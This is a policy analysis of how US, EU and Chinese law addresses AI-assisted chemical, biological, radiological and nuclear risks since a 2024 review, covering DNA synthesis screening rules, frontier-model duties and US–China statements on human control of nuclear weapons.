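China's "three most important AI regulations" cover recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI. The first governs systems that choose what people see online, such as news feeds and product rankings. The second requires labels on some AI-generated or altered media, such as deepfakes, and the third governs chatbots and similar services. All three mainly concern information that reaches the public. The generative AI measures forbid content that endangers national security or promotes terrorism, and a regulator could probably use that rule against a chatbot that gave out instructions for a nerve agent. But the rule applies to what a service produces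 and doesn't specifically require the developer to find out whether a model could help with a weapon. The measures also don't apply to a design tool that a research institute uses internally. The review's finding about China is therefore better supported than its finding about the EU.

### Weapons law that already applied

McKernon and Cheng looked for CBRN provisions in AI law. They did not survey the laws on weapons and dangerous materials, many of which apply whether or not an attacker uses AI.

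Epstein and colleagues describe several US rules that bear on synthetic DNA. The select agent regulations control who may possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, and they cover some viral genomes even when made from scratch. Export rules restrict sending dangerous agents and some of their genetic material abroad. Since 2004, making the smallpox virus without authorisation has been a crime, with a sentence of 25 years to life. China has had a biosecurity law since 2021, the EU controls exports of dual-use goods, and China and every EU member state have joined the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons.

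This is consistent with the review's narrow claim about rules for AI models, but it makes "wholly insufficient" harder to assess, because an attacker who builds a biological weapon already breaks the law at several points. The gap mostly concerns people who might unintentionally help an attacker. AI developers had no specific duty to stop their models from giving such help, and DNA suppliers had no general duty to screen orders. Proposals to require screening go back about 20 years, but Epstein and colleagues note that governments have still not put them into practice.

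Export law also had a gap for design tools. Moulange and colleagues explain that the Commerce Department's rules exempt most software that anyone can download from the internet, which is how scientists often publish design tools.

### What McKernon and Cheng proposed

Their main proposal is "mandatory safety and security requirements for dual-use models". They don't specify which tests a model should have to pass, how well developers should protect its weights, who should enforce the rules, or whether a government should be able to block a release. They mention, without endorsing it, a more concrete idea from a letter by the American senator Mitt Romney and others, which is to require a licence for powerful AI intended for chemical engineering, bioengineering or nuclear development.

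McKernon and Cheng call more clearly for mandatory synthesis screening. They write that "we urgently need" it, though only in their background on biology and not in their conclusions. A legislature could start by applying the April 2024 framework to every supplier and customer. McKernon and Cheng don't discuss how to do this, or what to do about suppliers in countries without such a law.

Their call for long-term collaboration between the two kinds of expert and policymakers is sensible, but they don't propose an institution to organise it or a way to share secret information. The order already required Homeland Security to consult AI laboratories, academics and outside testers, which is a modest version of such collaboration.

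McKernon and Cheng describe dangers involving cybersecurity and the military but propose no rule for either. They warn that AI involved in decisions about CBRN weapons would need "exceptional value alignment", meaning that its goals would have to match those of its human operators very closely. They don't say how anyone could verify this, or whether armed forces should keep AI out of such decisions until someone can.

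### The paper on biological design tools

McKernon and Cheng refer readers to other work for more detail, including OpenAI's early-warning study and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The policy document among these is *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, which they call "practical". People from several research and biosecurity organisations wrote it and presented it at a machine-learning workshop in 2023.

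Moulange and colleagues argue that rules written for large language models will often fail for design tools. A few companies build the largest language models, whereas academic laboratories and start-ups worldwide build design tools, often cheaply. Many publish the weights, so users can remove any safeguards. It's also hard to decide which tools are dangerous, because the same program may help design a vaccine or a pathogen.

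They offer a menu of 25 measures and consider seven especially promising:

1. testing models for dangerous capabilities
2. giving users a way to report dangerous behaviour or security flaws
3. structured access, where users reach a model through a controlled online service and can't download it
4. checking who the users are
5. synthesis screening
6. securing laboratory equipment, for example by building screening into benchtop synthesizers
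7. public infrastructure for sharing models safely, since small laboratories may not be able to afford it.

Some of these measures conflict with the way biologists work. Publishing a tool's weights lets other scientists check and improve it, but it makes structured access impossible. Moulange and colleagues acknowledge the conflict but don't settle when safety should take priority.

The paper is much more specific than the review about the kinds of action available, but it is far from a draft law. It doesn't define a "biological design tool of concern", set a pass mark for the tests or list who should have access. Moulange and colleagues chose the seven measures by discussing which seemed feasible and effective, and they describe their proposals as theoretical and in need of testing. They also expected misuse to come first from skilled, well-funded groups such as state weapons programmes.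 If so, checking users' identities may be less effective than it sounds, because a government laboratory can look like a legitimate customer.

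## Have the gaps been closed since?

The gaps have only partly closed. California and the EU now impose binding duties on developers of the most capable AI models, and the White House has written a much stricter rule on buying synthetic DNA, which takes full effect in October 2027. But no American law yet requires every DNA supplier to screen orders, and the promises about AI and nuclear weapons are political statements that nobody can enforce.

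### What Executive Order 14110 left behind

The Department of Homeland Security sent its report on AI and CBRN threats to the White House in April 2024, shortly before the review came out, but released it only in June (Axios, *DHS*, 2024). McKernon and Cheng therefore couldn't have read it. The department largely agreed with them about the danger. It warned that AI may make attacks more likely, and pointed to limits in American biological and chemical security rules and their enforcement (ExecutiveGov, *DHS Releases Report on Impact of AI on CBRN Threats*). Mary Ellen Callahan, whose office wrote the report, told GZERO Media that AI would "lower barriers to entry for all actors" (*How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*).

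The Department of Homeland Security recommended milder remedies than McKernon and Cheng did. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* describes the recommendations as an extension of promises that AI companies had already made. They were modest, given that Executive Order 14110 had called for the department's advice on how to regulate dangerous models.

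Other agencies did not finish their work under the order. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made companies report on their models every quarter, but never issued a final version. Epstein and colleagues found that when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, NIST had not produced its technical specifications for synthesis screening, nor Homeland Security its stress tests. The revocation also ended the companies' duty to report, including the lower threshold for biological models.

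Some of the work continued after the order was revoked. The National Academies completed their study, and an international standard that NIST had been helping to write since 2023 already covered screening of double-stranded DNA orders of 50 base pairs or more. The 2024 screening framework was a separate document, so the revocation did not automatically cancel it, but did put its standing in doubt. The framework's condition on research grants was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. On 5 May, a new order required the framework to be rewritten.

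### Executive Order 14292 and eighteen months of uncertainty

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), on 5 May 2025. The order is mainly about "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, and does not mention AI. It gave OSTP 90 days to "revise or replace" the screening framework and add penalties. OSTP also had 180 days to produce a strategy for research that receives no federal money, including screening, and to propose legislation if the government lacked the necessary powers.

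This second instruction addressed the biggest gap in the 2024 framework. But the deadlines fell in August and November 2025, and by June 2026 Epstein and colleagues could find neither document. Researchers had told them they didn't know which rules applied. Some believed voluntary guidance from 2023 was still in effect, while others thought the 2024 framework had cancelled it. The health department's web page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, said only that agencies would revise or replace the framework.

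In June 2026, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to OSTP to ask whether it was considering tighter rules and what powers it needed from Congress. By then, American researchers were less clear about screening than they had been when McKernon and Cheng called the rules insufficient.

### How the new screening policy works

The White House finally issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026. Two organisations have published guides to it: the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, and a provider of research-compliance training, in CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The system has five steps:

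1. NIST writes the screening standards and maintains the list of sequences of concern, along with the algorithm for identifying them.
2. NIST tests the "screeners", which check orders for those sequences, and verifies the ones that meet its standards.
3. Suppliers send every order of 50 or more nucleotides to a verified screener. They also check their customers' identities, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
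4. The health department, working with the Department of Agriculture, publishes a list of "Adherent Suppliers" that meet the requirements.
5. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another grantee, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from suppliers on that list.

Suppose a university laboratory with a federal grant orders a gene 900 nucleotides long. The laboratory must choose a listed supplier, which passes the sequence to a verified screener. If the screener flags the sequence, it alerts federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports any concern it cannot resolve with the customer.

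The main change from 2024 is that suppliers no longer vouch for themselves:

| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who confirms that the screening works? | The supplier | NIST |
| Shortest order to screen | 200 nucleotides, then 50 from October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Minimum time to keep records | 3 years | 8 years |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Checks on buyers, then built-in screening from October 2026 | The machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |

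NSTM-6 allows some offline use of benchtop machines, under conditions that NIST must verify.

A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. A university that falsely claimed to comply could also face a case for defrauding the government under the False Claims Act, because the policy makes compliance relevant to government payments.

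The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, so screening at 50 nucleotides will begin about a year later than planned under the old framework.

Independent testing should help, because earlier checks did not always work. Epstein and colleagues recount a 2024 test in which 36 of 38 companies supplied disguised DNA related to the 1918 influenza virus. An industry group called the test misleading because the companies knew the orders came from prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. That is a fair reason not to assume a stranger could buy the same DNA, but it also suggests that suppliers can be less suspicious of orders from respected institutions.

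AI makes DNA orders harder to screen. In October 2025, researchers from Microsoft, DNA companies and other organisations showed that AI-designed proteins could evade some screening tools. They also developed a patch, after which the tools missed only 3% of the malicious sequences in a second test. McKernon and Cheng had feared that combining design tools with made-to-order DNA would be dangerous, and this experiment is direct evidence that AI can weaken screening. It also shows that continued testing and updates can restore much of the lost protection. NIST is now responsible for that work.

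### Who can still buy without screening?

NSTM-6 binds only buyers with federal life-science funding. A private company, a privately funded laboratory or an individual can still use a supplier that screens nothing. The policy encourages screening of all orders, but NTI notes that the policy has no means of enforcing this. A supplier with both kinds of customer may well screen everyone for simplicity, but one that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

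The share of research outside the rule is fairly small. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. This figure doesn't measure how much risk the policy removes, because an attacker can choose where to buy and will prefer a supplier that doesn't check.

Citing the journal *Science*, the Chinese newspaper journalist 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but saw other weaknesses. Drew Endy of Stanford called verified screening real progress but doubted whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT found important wording vague and worried that people could still use short sequences to get around the checks. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy covers newly sold benchtop synthesizers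 but not the many already in laboratories. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs.

Gronvall also argued that screening is only one defence, because people can alter pathogens without ordering a whole new sequence. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic. This is a good reason to add other defences, but it doesn't justify leaving private buyers out of screening.

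NIST's funding may be the most urgent problem. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", and the rest of the system depends on those duties. If NIST can't verify screeners, suppliers can't qualify in the intended way. A later president could also revise or cancel the policy, as President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.

### Why supporters want an act of Congress

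Only legislation could reliably cover the whole American market. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. The bill would require every company that sells synthetic DNA, RNA or benchtop synthesizers in the United States to screen orders and check customers, regardless of who funds the purchase. The Commerce Department would have to draw up a list of sequences of concern.

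GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) describes a letter of 3 June 2026 in which researchers, technologists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. One of the organisers says in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) that the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American DNA companies. The DNA companies' support is especially significant because the rules would bind them. Responsible suppliers already pay for screening and have to compete with firms that don't. AI companies give up much less by supporting a rule on DNA suppliers than by accepting one on their own models.

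The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. Neither bill had become law by 12 November 2026, when NTI was still urging the sponsors to combine the two and aim for enactment early in the next Congress. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them unless Congress acts before early January 2027.

Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, think a national requirement could affect suppliers far beyond the United States. American buyers make about 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, so foreign suppliers would have a strong reason to comply. They also warn that strict rules could favour large companies that can afford to comply. Affordable screening services for small firms would reduce that risk. Hopkins is very probably the adviser whom McKernon and Cheng thanked.

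### American rules for AI models

McKernon and Cheng mainly proposed mandatory safety and security requirements for the models themselves. The closest American law is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

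These large developers must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Under the law, these risks include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident by giving "expert-level assistance" with a CBRN weapon. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

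SB 53 is binding and names CBRN weapons, so it partly closes the gap the review identified. However, developers choose their own danger thresholds and safeguards, so a company could comply by following a weak plan. The law also has no lower compute threshold for biological models, so it misses most design tools, including some that Executive Order 14110 would have covered.

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced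 models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

These events show that the government can stop a model's release, a power McKernon and Cheng never explicitly proposed, but they don't establish a CBRN standard. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework, so outsiders can't know which dangers it tests for or what a model must do to pass. Companies can't easily prepare for secret requirements, and the public can't tell whether officials apply them consistently.

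A separate White House policy of July 2026 covers high-risk life-science research. In Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, describes its principles: some research is too risky to pursue, the whole biomedical field must monitor its risks, and researchers, institutions and funders must be accountable for their reporting. The policy may catch dangerous uses of AI in a laboratory, but that is different from requiring AI developers to make a model safe before release.

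### Europe's duties become enforceable

The EU has filled in much of the detail missing from Article 55 of the AI Act. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lists four systemic risks that developers who sign must always assess: CBRN, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The CBRN category covers attacks and accidents. It includes models that make weapons easier to obtain or more harmful, the two effects McKernon and Cheng worried about.

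For each risk, a developer must work out how its model could cause harm, test the model, and compare the results with limits it set in advance. If the risk is too high, the developer must add safeguards or hold back the model. It must also explain its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets Article 55 of the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require safeguards and order a model off the market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

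This is the strongest response so far to the review's call for mandatory requirements. But developers propose their own limits for acceptable risk, and the AI Office has to judge whether they are good enough. Many biological design tools probably remain outside the Act.

The proposed EU Biotech Act, which the Commission introduced in December 2025, would deal with the physical side. Anyone selling synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU would have to screen orders and check customers, and sellers of benchtop synthesizers would have to check their buyers. National authorities would audit suppliers, which could be fined up to 5% of their annual worldwide revenue. Unlike NSTM-6, the Act would apply regardless of who funds the buyer. But it was still under consideration when Mehta and Hopkins wrote in October 2026, and they expected adoption in 2027.

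### China names the danger but doesn't regulate it directly

China has also become more explicit about CBRN risks. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee and China's cyber-emergency centre released in September 2025, warns that AI could help extremists or terrorists acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It advises developers to keep sensitive information about such weapons out of training data. The framework is guidance, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal.

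China's national legislature approved changes to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. A new article on AI commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical standards and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The law is binding, and the article gives regulators a legal basis for more detailed rules, but it does not itself make developers test for CBRN weapons. It also doesn't mention these weapons, although China's non-binding guidance does.

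On synthesis screening, Mehta and Hopkins call China the largest market without national guidance. Some major Chinese suppliers, including BGI and Tsingke Biotech, belong to an international industry group whose members agree to screen, but other suppliers can decide for themselves whether to do so. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it.

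### Human control of nuclear weapons

McKernon and Cheng mentioned reports of US–Chinese talks on keeping AI out of nuclear command. The clearest result came six months after their review, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024. According to the White House's published account, both leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's account included the same point. Both governments therefore put this commitment in writing, but it is not a treaty, and neither side can inspect the other's systems.

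It is also narrow, because a human could still make the final decision while relying on AI to detect an attack, assess it and recommend a response. If the AI gave a false warning and there were only minutes to react, human control might offer little protection.

Later statements have been broader and less firm. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, China said in its account of the meeting that AI should remain "always under human control", and Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, as Catherine Thorbecke recounts in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. The two countries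 have a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which the United States announced after a summit in September 2026. These could help officials clear up a dangerous misunderstanding, but they don't restrict what either military may build.
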